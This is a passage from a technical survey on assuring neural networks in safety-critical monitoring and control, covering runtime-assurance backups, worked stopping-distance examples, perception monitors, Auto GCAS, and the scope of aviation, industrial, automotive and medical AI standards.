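Neither study measured whether alerts save lives. Boussina and colleagues examined this for COMPOSER, a neural network that the University of California San Diego introduced in two emergency departments. They reported in 2024 that the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends, a relative reduction of 17%. But they compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes in care could explain part of the difference.

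A randomised trial by Arabi and colleagues, published at the end of 2024, gives firmer evidence for alerts in general. In five Saudi hospitals, 45 wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not a neural network. The trial therefore shows that a warning can help when staff respond to it, but it did not test whether a neural network would help more.

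### When treatment changes the record

Once a hospital acts on alarms, its records no longer show what would have happened without them. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and the monitor warns about 60 of them in time. Staff treat all 60, and 20 of them never meet the criteria for sepsis. The records then contain 80 cases of sepsis, 40 of them with an earlier alarm. The monitor's measured detection rate is 50% instead of the true 60%, and the 20 patients it helped most count as false alarms.

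Better treatment makes the figures worse. If staff had prevented sepsis in 50 of the 60 patients, the records would contain 50 cases and only 10 correct alarms, a detection rate of 20%. A network retrained on these records could learn that the early signs of sepsis are harmless and stop warning about them, because many patients with those signs would never have developed sepsis.

Developers can avoid this by first running the monitor silently, recording its alarms without showing them to anyone. This gives a fair estimate of how often it is right under existing care, but not of whether staff would respond or patients would benefit. To measure the benefit, a hospital can switch the alarms on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths or organ damage there with those in the other wards. That comparison does not require deciding which alarms were true. A plant operator who shuts down a pump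 after an alarm also cannot be sure that it would have failed, but can open it and look for damage.

### Industrial and nuclear plant

The investigation with 24 companies that Lennox summarised in 2001 used neural networks to detect faults in a vitrification process, which turns material into glass. It concluded that networks could improve industrial monitoring and control but might not be justified in many applications. The TSB-AD results suggest that this conclusion still holds.

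In *Intelligent Monitoring of a Complex, Non-Linear System using Artificial Neural Networks*, Weller (1997) designed an advisory system for the operators of a pressurised water reactor. When a reactor develops a fault, operators must interpret many instruments quickly, and they have the least time when the fault is most severe. One set of networks diagnoses the fault and a second predicts how the plant will behave next, while the operator stays in control. The diagnostic networks learned from simulated readings to recognise events such as a coolant leak, a steam leak or a dropped control rod, and Weller also tried them on pairs of simultaneous faults.

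Diagnosis in this design resembles static recognition because a network assigns a set of readings to a known class. Prediction is harder because errors accumulate when forecasts build on earlier ones, as they do in learned simulators. Weller found that the number of different conditions a single network had to predict was a key factor, and chose to build the forecast from smaller networks that each represent part of the plant. Weller concluded from these simulations that such a system was feasible.

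Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes similar uses nearly three decades later. Machine learning might predict when a component needs maintenance, detect that a system is close to failing or find anomalies in inspection data. The report does not say that British plants have adopted these uses. It recommends a survey to find out what operators and suppliers want to deploy.

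Adelard points out that failures of other components can produce unfamiliar inputs, on which an AI component is least predictable. But a plant needs a monitor to detect those failures. A network that predicts normal readings is partly protected because a strange prediction usually produces a large residual, which triggers an alarm. A network that sorts readings into known faults lacks this protection and may report the wrong fault with high confidence.

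The consequences of a missed fault also depend on what the monitor replaces. If a plant adds a network but keeps its usual inspections, a missed fault leaves it about as safe as it was without the network, unless staff become less attentive. If the operator uses the network to justify inspecting a pump every two years instead of every year, a missed fault may go unnoticed for an extra year, so the same network needs a much stronger safety argument.

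### When monitoring reduces to static recognition

Some monitoring tasks can use the method for scans almost unchanged. This works if a short stretch of signal contains everything needed to judge it, experts agree on the labels, a moderate delay does no harm, and acting on one result does not alter later inputs. A technician who records a pump's vibration once a month and uses a network to check the bearing for wear has a static task. The sleep monitor Questar also had a static task, since nobody treated the patient during the night on the basis of its output.

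Even then, by the 3/*n* rule, a monitor must detect about 60 deteriorating patients in time, with no misses, before its developers can claim that it misses fewer than 5%. A ward with two such patients a day could collect 60 cases in a month. A plant with one serious leak every ten years would need 600 years to collect as many, so its developers would have to rely on simulated leaks or records from many similar plants.

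The task stays dynamic if the meaning of a reading depends on a long history, if people respond to the alarms while the process continues, or if normal behaviour changes. As a pump ages, for example, its vibration gradually increases, and a frozen network will raise more and more false alarms. Retraining the network on recent recordings would stop these alarms but might also cause it to classify a worn bearing as normal. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method whose anomaly score can be read directly as a false-alarm rate, but still lists reliable adaptation to changing normal behaviour as a task for future research. Until researchers solve this problem, someone has to inspect the pump before each retraining to make sure that the new recordings show a healthy machine.

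## Backup controllers and limits enforced while the system runs

A monitor can detect that a controller is taking a plant towards danger, but something else has to prevent the harm. In runtime assurance, a trusted component checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. The F-15's safety monitors worked this way, as did the local control system that checked each instruction for Google's cooling plant. The trusted component doesn't depend on how the network computes its actions, so in principle one safety argument could cover any type of network.

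### Network, backup, monitor and switch

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", which Seto and others proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aircraft in 2001. In this arrangement, a simple, fully understood controller protects a complex one that performs better. The standards organisation ASTM International now publishes an aviation standard for it, F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind, but the same parts are easy to recognise in a driverless car.

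| Part in F3269 | What it does | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the system in normal operation, without being trusted | Neural network that sets the acceleration |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them | Comparison of radar readings with the car's speed |
| Safety monitor | Selects which controller is in charge | Comparison of the distance to an obstacle with the distance needed to stop |
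| Switch | Passes on the selected controller's output | Link from the network or the backup to the brakes and motor |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Full braking |

The trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the network's job would otherwise require. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet aviation's strictest level. The backup may perform worse than the network, but it has to work wherever the network is allowed to operate. Engineers therefore check, for each intended operating condition, that a monitor would detect trouble and a backup could deal with it. If either is missing, they have to develop it or forbid the network to operate in that condition.

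This arrangement can make testing far cheaper. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour by counting failures takes 30 million hours. Suppose instead that developers show two things: the network needs rescuing less than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in fewer than one rescue in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, they need 30,000 hours without a rescue and 3,000 successful test rescues. The combined rate is then below

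10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

although the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90%. The calculation also assumes that the test rescues resemble those the network will need. If the network gets into trouble mainly on ice, where the brakes are weakest too, rescues tested on dry roads say little about the real rate.

### When the car has to start braking

The monitor must act while the backup can still recover the system. Suppose that a network drives a car at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and that the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, but switching at 10 m would be too late. Braking takes 0.3 seconds to begin, and during that time the network may still be accelerating at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car

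- travels 10 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 3.09 m before braking begins,
- reaches a speed of 10 + 2 × 0.3 = 10.6 m/s, and
- needs another 10.6²/(2 × 5) = 11.24 m to stop.

The switch must therefore come at about 14.3 m. If it came at 10 m, the car would hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s. For speed *v*, acceleration *a*, delay *τ* and braking *b*, the switching distance is

*vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*).

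F3269 separates the boundary that the system must never cross (here, contact with the obstacle) from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. The distance between them depends on details unrelated to the network's accuracy.

| Change to the example | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 15.8 m |
| The network may accelerate at 4 m/s² | 15.7 m |
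| The road is wet and the car brakes at 3 m/s² | 21.8 m |

The network's weights do not appear in the formula, so developers should be able to retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the promise of the architecture, but argues that a widely used certification pattern breaks it. The separation could easily break in the car example too. The 2 m/s² limit holds for any network if it is the most the motor can deliver. But if it is only the hardest acceleration engineers have seen from the present network, a retrained one might accelerate at 4 m/s². The monitor would still switch at 14.3 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at 3.7 m/s.

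Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the obstacle is another car that drives off, the distance soon rises above the threshold. Returning control at once could start a cycle in which the network accelerates, the backup brakes and the network accelerates again. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must prevent this rapid switching, called chattering. One way is to return control only when the distance is well above the threshold.

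### Correcting an action instead of replacing the controller

A gentler variant leaves the network in control and changes its action only as much as safety requires. At each step, a program called an action filter looks for the action *u* that

minimises (*u* − *u*ₙ)², subject to *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*(state),

where *u*ₙ is the network's proposal and *h* is a barrier function, which is zero or positive only in safe states. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

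The earlier vessel has a limit of 60 °C, with *h* = 60 − temperature and *γ* = 0.2. Suppose it loses 1 °C per step and each percentage point of valve opening adds 0.1 °C.

| Temperature | Largest opening allowed | Network's proposal | Opening applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 °C | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| 59 °C | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| 60 °C | 10% | 45% | 10% |

At 60 °C, an opening of 10% exactly balances the heat loss, so the vessel can stay at its limit without exceeding it.

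The filter avoids the sudden change of a full switch, but engineers need an equation for how every possible action changes the plant. For a switch, they need to know only how the backup behaves and the worst the network could do before the backup takes over. A filter also needs at least one permitted action at every step. Suppose a chemical reaction starts to add 2 °C per step. Even with the valve shut, the vessel warms by 1 °C per step, and at 59 °C no valve position meets the condition. The engineers would have to add a cooling valve and let the filter control it too.

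Choosing *h* also takes care. For the car, the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance works better than the distance alone. A moving car cannot stop at once, and this difference reaches zero while the car still has just enough room to stop.

### Monitors that watch the network itself

The braking rule needs a reliable distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume it perceives its surroundings correctly. For a factory robot with a laser scanner, engineers can express "must not collide with a human" as a comparison of two distances. They cannot easily write such a rule for the pixels of a camera image, and the network that interprets the image may be wrong.

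Researchers have therefore built monitors that watch the recognition network while it runs. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, group them by what they read:

- **Inputs.** A second network, trained on familiar images, tries to reconstruct each new one. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
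- **Internal layers.** The monitor stores the range of values that each unit produced during training. If a unit always stayed between 0.2 and 3.1 and now produces 5, the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Outputs.** The monitor checks how confident the network is, or whether related outputs agree, such as the edges of objects in the image and in the network's estimate of depth.

Schotschneider and colleagues find that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but are poor at detecting subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitors of internal layers reveal more but often need a lot of computing. Output monitors are simple but can miss errors, because networks can be very confident about wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. No single monitor covers all the risks, so Schotschneider and colleagues recommend combining several.

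The survey lists 16 monitoring methods and the kinds of error each can detect, but not how often they miss errors or raise false alarms. All 16 are designed for networks that interpret images or similar sensor data, and none for controllers. Researchers tested six of them on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than images of a street in the rain.

Ferreira and colleagues add that much of the research judges monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. They think it should judge them by how well they detect wrong outputs, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and misread an ordinary one. Even a monitor that does well on this measure may be hard to use because it raises too many false alarms. If a network misreads 1% of 10,000 images, and its monitor flags 90% of the misreadings and 5% of the correct readings, the monitor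 catches 90 errors, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. At ten images a second, a car that braked at every alarm would brake needlessly about once every two seconds.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include such monitors in a template safety argument for Britain's defence laboratory. The template uses separate guards for a learned component's environment, health and behaviour, and lists reasons why each part of the argument might fail. Developers still have to supply evidence that the guards work together.

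### A table of the network's known mistakes

Engineers can correct a network exactly if they have a complete list of right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Small networks again replace a large table of advice. The developers test the networks on every entry and store the ones they get wrong in a much smaller table, called a safety net. In operation, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed there.

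| | Horizontal advice (turn left or right) | Vertical advice (climb or descend) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the original tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both versions would fit in a modern flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues tried networks with different depths, widths and types of unit. For this task, none of these choices affected correctness, because a less accurate network just needs a larger table of corrections.

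The "100% correct" guarantee covers only the situations in the original tables, and the program rounds anything in between to the nearest one. The tables contain 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about 9° apart, so the rounded angle can be off by up to about 4.5°. Damour and others proved agreement over continuous ranges for an earlier safety net, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

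Agreement with a table also doesn't prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran's backward search from collision states could help here, because it also relied on rounding the inputs to a grid. But the horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale system covering the full range would need about 1.2 billion situations for each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Nobody has a table of right answers for a camera-driven car.

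### Ground-collision avoidance on F-16s and light aircraft

The backup with the best service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it. The standard F3269 allows a person to take the place of the complex function and uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example.

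Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service.

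The saves are strong evidence that a last-moment backup can work on a fast and demanding machine. They are weaker evidence for neural networks, because pilots get into trouble in familiar ways, such as fainting or concentrating too long on a target, while a network might fly into danger in a way the designers did not anticipate. However, the terrain map is the same whoever is flying, so the monitor would be equally useful if the danger was hitting the ground.

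In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA version of the system for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. They also replayed over 8,000 real flights. On more than 30% of them, the system would have intervened at least once without need, mostly near airports, where aircraft descend to land. The system is supposed to stay inactive near runways, but this sometimes failed. Practice for emergency landings also triggered it, and errors in the recorded altitudes caused a few of the interventions.

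A backup that fails in 1.5% or 2% of emergencies falls in the SIL 1 band for functions that rarely have to act. It would reduce the danger from an unreliable controller by a factor of 50 to 70, but that is not enough to make an arbitrary network safe. If the network flew towards the ground once every 1,000 hours, the aircraft would still crash about once every 50,000 to 70,000 hours.

### Caution and usefulness

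The light-aircraft results show that a cautious rule can cancel the benefit of the controller it protects. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system needs more tuning, because few pilots would tolerate so many interruptions. The Air Force had the same concern about fighters, which often fly low on purpose. One of Air Combat Command's requirements is that Auto GCAS should activate only when needed to prevent a collision.

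A monitor that always assumed a wet road would brake the car 21.8 m from an obstacle instead of 14.3 m. Cars in city traffic often follow one another more closely than that, so a crude rule that treated every car ahead as stationary would keep the backup in charge for much of the journey. Engineers can reduce the margin by measuring the grip of the road or the speed of the car ahead, but they then need evidence that those measurements are reliable enough to depend on. An action filter may also help, because easing off the accelerator early can avoid full braking later.

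Developers should therefore report how often the backup takes over needlessly as well as how often it fails, because a monitor that never let the network control the system would get a perfect score on failures alone.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

A car can usually stop if its neural network fails, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and an insulin pump cannot take back a dose. One answer is a backup that keeps the system running safely but can do less than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference in ability as fundamental to the simplex design. For example, a conventional autopilot could hold an aircraft level at a safe altitude while the network is out of action. That autopilot needs full assurance, but it can be far simpler than a controller that flies the whole mission.

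The insulin pump can use a version of the braking rule. Suppose that each unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, that the level is now 150 and that it must not fall below 70. If the backup can only withhold further insulin, the amount still active in the body must never exceed

(150 − 70) / 40 = 2 units.

The monitor has to block a dose that would break this limit, because acting after the glucose falls would be too late. Exercise or a skipped meal could lower the glucose further, so a real limit would need a margin for them.

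In some situations, no backup works. The X-15 pilot in an upside-down dive, for example, had little left to switch to. For such cases, F3269 has only the coverage rule, which forbids the system from entering an unrecoverable state under the network's control. The permitted region may then be too small for the network to be useful.

### When the monitor and the network share a sensor

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the network may be misled by the same sensor errors. If the radar reports 20 m when the obstacle is 12 m away, the network continues and the monitor does not brake. The input manager in F3269 is meant to catch such errors by checking whether independent measurements are consistent. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s should get 1 m closer every 0.1 seconds, so a reading stuck at 20 m would fail the check, but a reading that was always 8 m too high would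 pass.

A second type of sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose that radar and camera each miss 1% of obstacles. Both would miss one obstacle in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about one in 200 if half of each sensor's misses came from the same heavy rain. Engineers can also leave a margin for sensor error. Miao, Darir and Mitra did this in their cruise control simulations, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

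*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile phone networks, discusses an earlier analysis by Kaczmarek. That analysis treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor and uses its measured miss rate, false alarm rate and delay to derive a limit on the risk of failure over a set period. The limit gives an assessor something definite to check, but it assumes that the monitor's errors occur at random, at rates developers can measure. If an attacker added 8 m to the radar reading only when the car approached an obstacle, the miss rate from earlier tests would no longer hold.

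### Finding the states from which recovery is possible

For the car, one line of algebra gives the states from which the backup can recover. Most plants have no such formula and have far too many possible states to examine one by one. Engineers can safely use a smaller set of states instead of the exact one, provided it contains only recoverable states, although the backup will then take over sooner than necessary.

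The other approach is to do the calculation while the system runs, and only for its present state. For example, every tenth of a second a program could calculate where the plant might be by the next check and whether the backup controller could still recover it from there. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this use of reachability analysis as a concrete basis for deciding when to switch to the backup. The calculation has to finish in time, and the switching rule has to account for any delay.

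*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies a similar idea to a learned controller. A monitor checks a certificate, such as a barrier function, in the region the system could soon reach, so no one has to prove in advance that the certificate holds throughout the safe set. In a case study in which one satellite approaches another, the monitor detected violations of the certificate and kept the system safe with little extra computation. It needed no access to the controller. One satellite task is far less evidence than the F-16 has accumulated, but unlike the F-16 record, it tests the method on a neural controller.

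A monitor that calculates during operation still depends on a model of the plant. If it assumes braking at 5 m/s² and the wet road allows only 3, the car will switch to the backup controller 14.3 m from the obstacle and hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. The monitor does rely on fewer assumptions than a proof about the whole system. Engineers have to know how well the brakes work and how much speed the car could gain in 0.3 seconds, but not how the network will behave for the rest of the journey.

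Runtime assurance is much less useful for a network that only gives warnings. A sepsis monitor, for example, takes no action that a backup could replace, and its most dangerous failure is failing to warn of a real case. A second program that could recognise every missed case would be a better monitor, so the hospital would use it instead.

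## What the standards cover and what designers must argue for themselves

A company can usually satisfy an assessor by showing that its product follows recognised standards. But according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, AI had no generally agreed norms for good safety practice, so developers had to argue for safety in other ways.

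Committees have drafted a good deal of guidance since then, but how much of it a designer can use depends on each document's scope, the clause that lists what it applies to. For a controller, the relevant parts of the scope are how the network may learn, whether its weights may change in service, and whether it may act or only advise.

### Aviation starts with supervised learning

Aviation engineers normally trace every line of code to a written requirement and test the software until every part of it has run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fails for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every unit takes part in every calculation.

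A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, is therefore writing a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Aviation standards grade functions by the harm their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) downwards. The first release of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. Reinforcement learning will get a separate document, a gap analysis due on 30 June 2027. A gap analysis identifies what a standard is missing, so any rules for reinforcement learning would come later.

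The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in response to the EU's AI Act. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a network is trained to find patterns in data without being given the right answers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not to more autonomous systems. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. It planned a second proposal for 2026, which would extend the framework to the rules for each field of aviation.

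The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, in which a small network replaces a slower conventional algorithm for recommending a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the existing rules. The FAA's first approvals will cover only what it calls "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not "learning" AI, which continues to change.

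The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. These characteristics suit the altitude adviser, but all six describe only a mapping from inputs to outputs.

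In the scalar example, the faulty controller that lets deviations grow (−0.15*x*) would have the same precision and expected error as the one that makes them die away (−0.85*x*). It would score better on sensitivity, because its output changes less when its input changes. An applicant with a controller would therefore need a seventh requirement, on how the aircraft and the network behave together over time.

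### A level A study that keeps the steering conventional

In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study of a level A function. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) invented a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy.

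The aircraft has a camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional flight management system combines the three estimates and produces steering commands, which an autopilot carries out. The networks are trained by supervised learning and then frozen, so their task is close to static recognition even though the aircraft uses their output to steer.

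The safety argument must establish that the requirements capture what the aircraft needs ("intent"), that the system meets them ("correctness"), and that anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm ("innocuity"). This structure could also suit a controller, but the evidence Paul and colleagues describe shows that much work remains even for perception.

The network learned from 179,327 images of one runway in a flight simulator. On stored test images, its mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, although the design also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. Three networks with the same weakness at night would give little protection against one another's errors. Stored images also cannot show how the estimates behave once the aircraft steers by them.

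A filter discards images that differ too much from the training data. This would be safe for a tumour classifier, because a doctor could look at the scan instead. But Paul and colleagues class the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic, because an aircraft moving fast along a runway cannot wait for a better image. The designers would have to show both that the filter rejects bad images and that it rarely removes all three estimates at once.

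A month earlier, the department published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and included autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. The report describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems, examines runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk, and recommends new standards specific to AI.

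NASA's advice to the FAA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), is narrower. It concentrates on feedforward networks that developers train offline with supervised learning and then freeze. It lists the kinds of evidence such a network needs, but leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger.

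### Industrial plant and nuclear sites

IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* says the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1. This is advice rather than a ban, so developers can still use AI at higher levels if they convince their assessor.

In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition will divide AI software into three classes taken from ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024.

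- **Class I:** developers can build and review the software using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would give the software the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, put a draft of Part 1 out for comment in 2025. The draft covers class I software, and class II software when combined with a further specification, TS 22440. It does not cover class III software.

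A network's class depends on what engineers can show about it, not on how it learned. A temperature controller with a few hundred weights might fall into class II, because engineers can calculate its reachable sets or prove that a barrier function holds. A network that uses camera images to steer through city traffic looks more like class III. Assessors could reasonably disagree about networks between these two, since they would first have to agree on which methods are good enough.

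TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. BSI describes the series as applying to all types of AI unless a passage states otherwise, so it does not exclude reinforcement learning. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore come out before TS 22440, which developers need for class II.

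None of these documents makes learning in service easy to justify. ISO/IEC warned in the final draft of TR 5469 that continual improvement undermines verification, because the software's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Adelard goes further in its 2026 report for the nuclear regulator ONR, arguing that developers of a network that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which it considers "likely to be infeasible in most cases". Adelard therefore assumes in most of the report that training ends before the network enters service. The report is a contractor's advice to ONR and sets no requirements for plant operators.

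The process industry's version of IEC 61508 is IEC 61511, a series that IEC reissued as a package in June 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety*, 2026). It covers safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, a logic controller and valves to bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. These systems are separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant, so a neural network can control the vessel without being part of the safety system. Rail engineers are more cautious. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the rail software standard, includes plans for guidance on AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

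### Cars, machines and medical software

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard requires. Carmakers therefore have a common reference, but it reflects less consensus than IEC 61508.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, is unusual in addressing changing behaviour directly. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The rule most clearly affects a network that learns in service. It is less clear whether it also covers one that finished learning in the factory, and a manufacturer would be wise to settle this with the assessment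 body early.

The regulation also requires that control systems of this kind not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This requirement covers the machine's behaviour over time, so it is more useful for a controller than a limit on average error. But it does not specify how a manufacturer should prove that a learning robot arm will stay inside its space. The practical solution will often be a conventional limit that the network cannot override.

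The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company include a plan for updating the AI in a medical device with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

An approved plan for future changes works well for a scan classifier, because the company can agree in advance on a test set and a minimum score for each new version. For an insulin controller, the plan would have to specify closed-loop tests, such as runs on simulated patients with limits on time spent with low glucose. Uncontrolled learning is still unacceptable under an approved plan, since the company must be able to describe the change before it happens.

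### The scopes side by side

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Learning it admits | Roles or risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft, target date 31 December | Separate gap analysis on reinforcement learning due June 2027 | Levels C and D in the first release |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (aviation) | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised; reinforcement learning later | Assistance and human–AI teaming |
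| FAA approvals (aviation) | Project by project | Frozen networks first | Low-risk functions first, such as altitude advice |
| IEC 61508, second edition (general) | In force | Not specific | AI not recommended above SIL 1 |
| IEC 61508, third edition (general) | Vote on Part 1 closed 13 November | Depends on class, not type of learning | Class I; class II with TS 22440 |
| TR 5469 (general) | Published 2024, guidance only | All types, with a warning about continual change | Both decisions and diagnosis |
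| TS 22440 (general) | Part 3 at committee draft in April | All types | AI within, guarded by or used to develop safety functions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published 2024 | AI in general | Electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted; applies from January 2027 | Self-evolving behaviour, with independent assessment | Safety functions of machines |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | In use | Updates that the company describes in advance | AI in medical devices |

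The aviation documents have the narrowest scope, while the general industrial ones exclude very little by type of learning. But even a document that applies to every type of AI can leave the designer of a controller to choose the properties, the tests and the amount of evidence.

### An easier first case or an unsettled one

Committees may have excluded reinforcement learning because they are sensibly starting with the most familiar case, not because engineers cannot agree about control. EUROCAE and EASA have both said that they will turn to reinforcement learning later, and EASA has also postponed generative AI, which raises quite different problems. ED-324's restriction to levels C and D applies to static recognition as well, so the first release also excludes an image classifier whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The FAA's policy is to start with simple, low-risk functions whatever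 the technology.

There is also evidence that the harder case is unsettled. Nabney and colleagues postponed neural controllers in 1997, and nearly three decades later aviation's committee is in much the same position. It has a document close to publication for one kind of learning and plans a list of gaps for the other. Paul and colleagues could invent any level A system and chose one in which conventional equipment does the steering. Their choice may reflect the models available to them as much as caution, but it gives little help to someone whose network sets the controls directly.

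The type of learning also doesn't reliably separate the easy cases from the hard ones. The Virginia researchers' insulin controller, which learned by imitation, would satisfy a rule that admits only frozen, supervised networks, but its small errors could still compound in a closed loop. Even if a document's scope includes "supervised learning", its methods may not be sufficient for a supervised controller.

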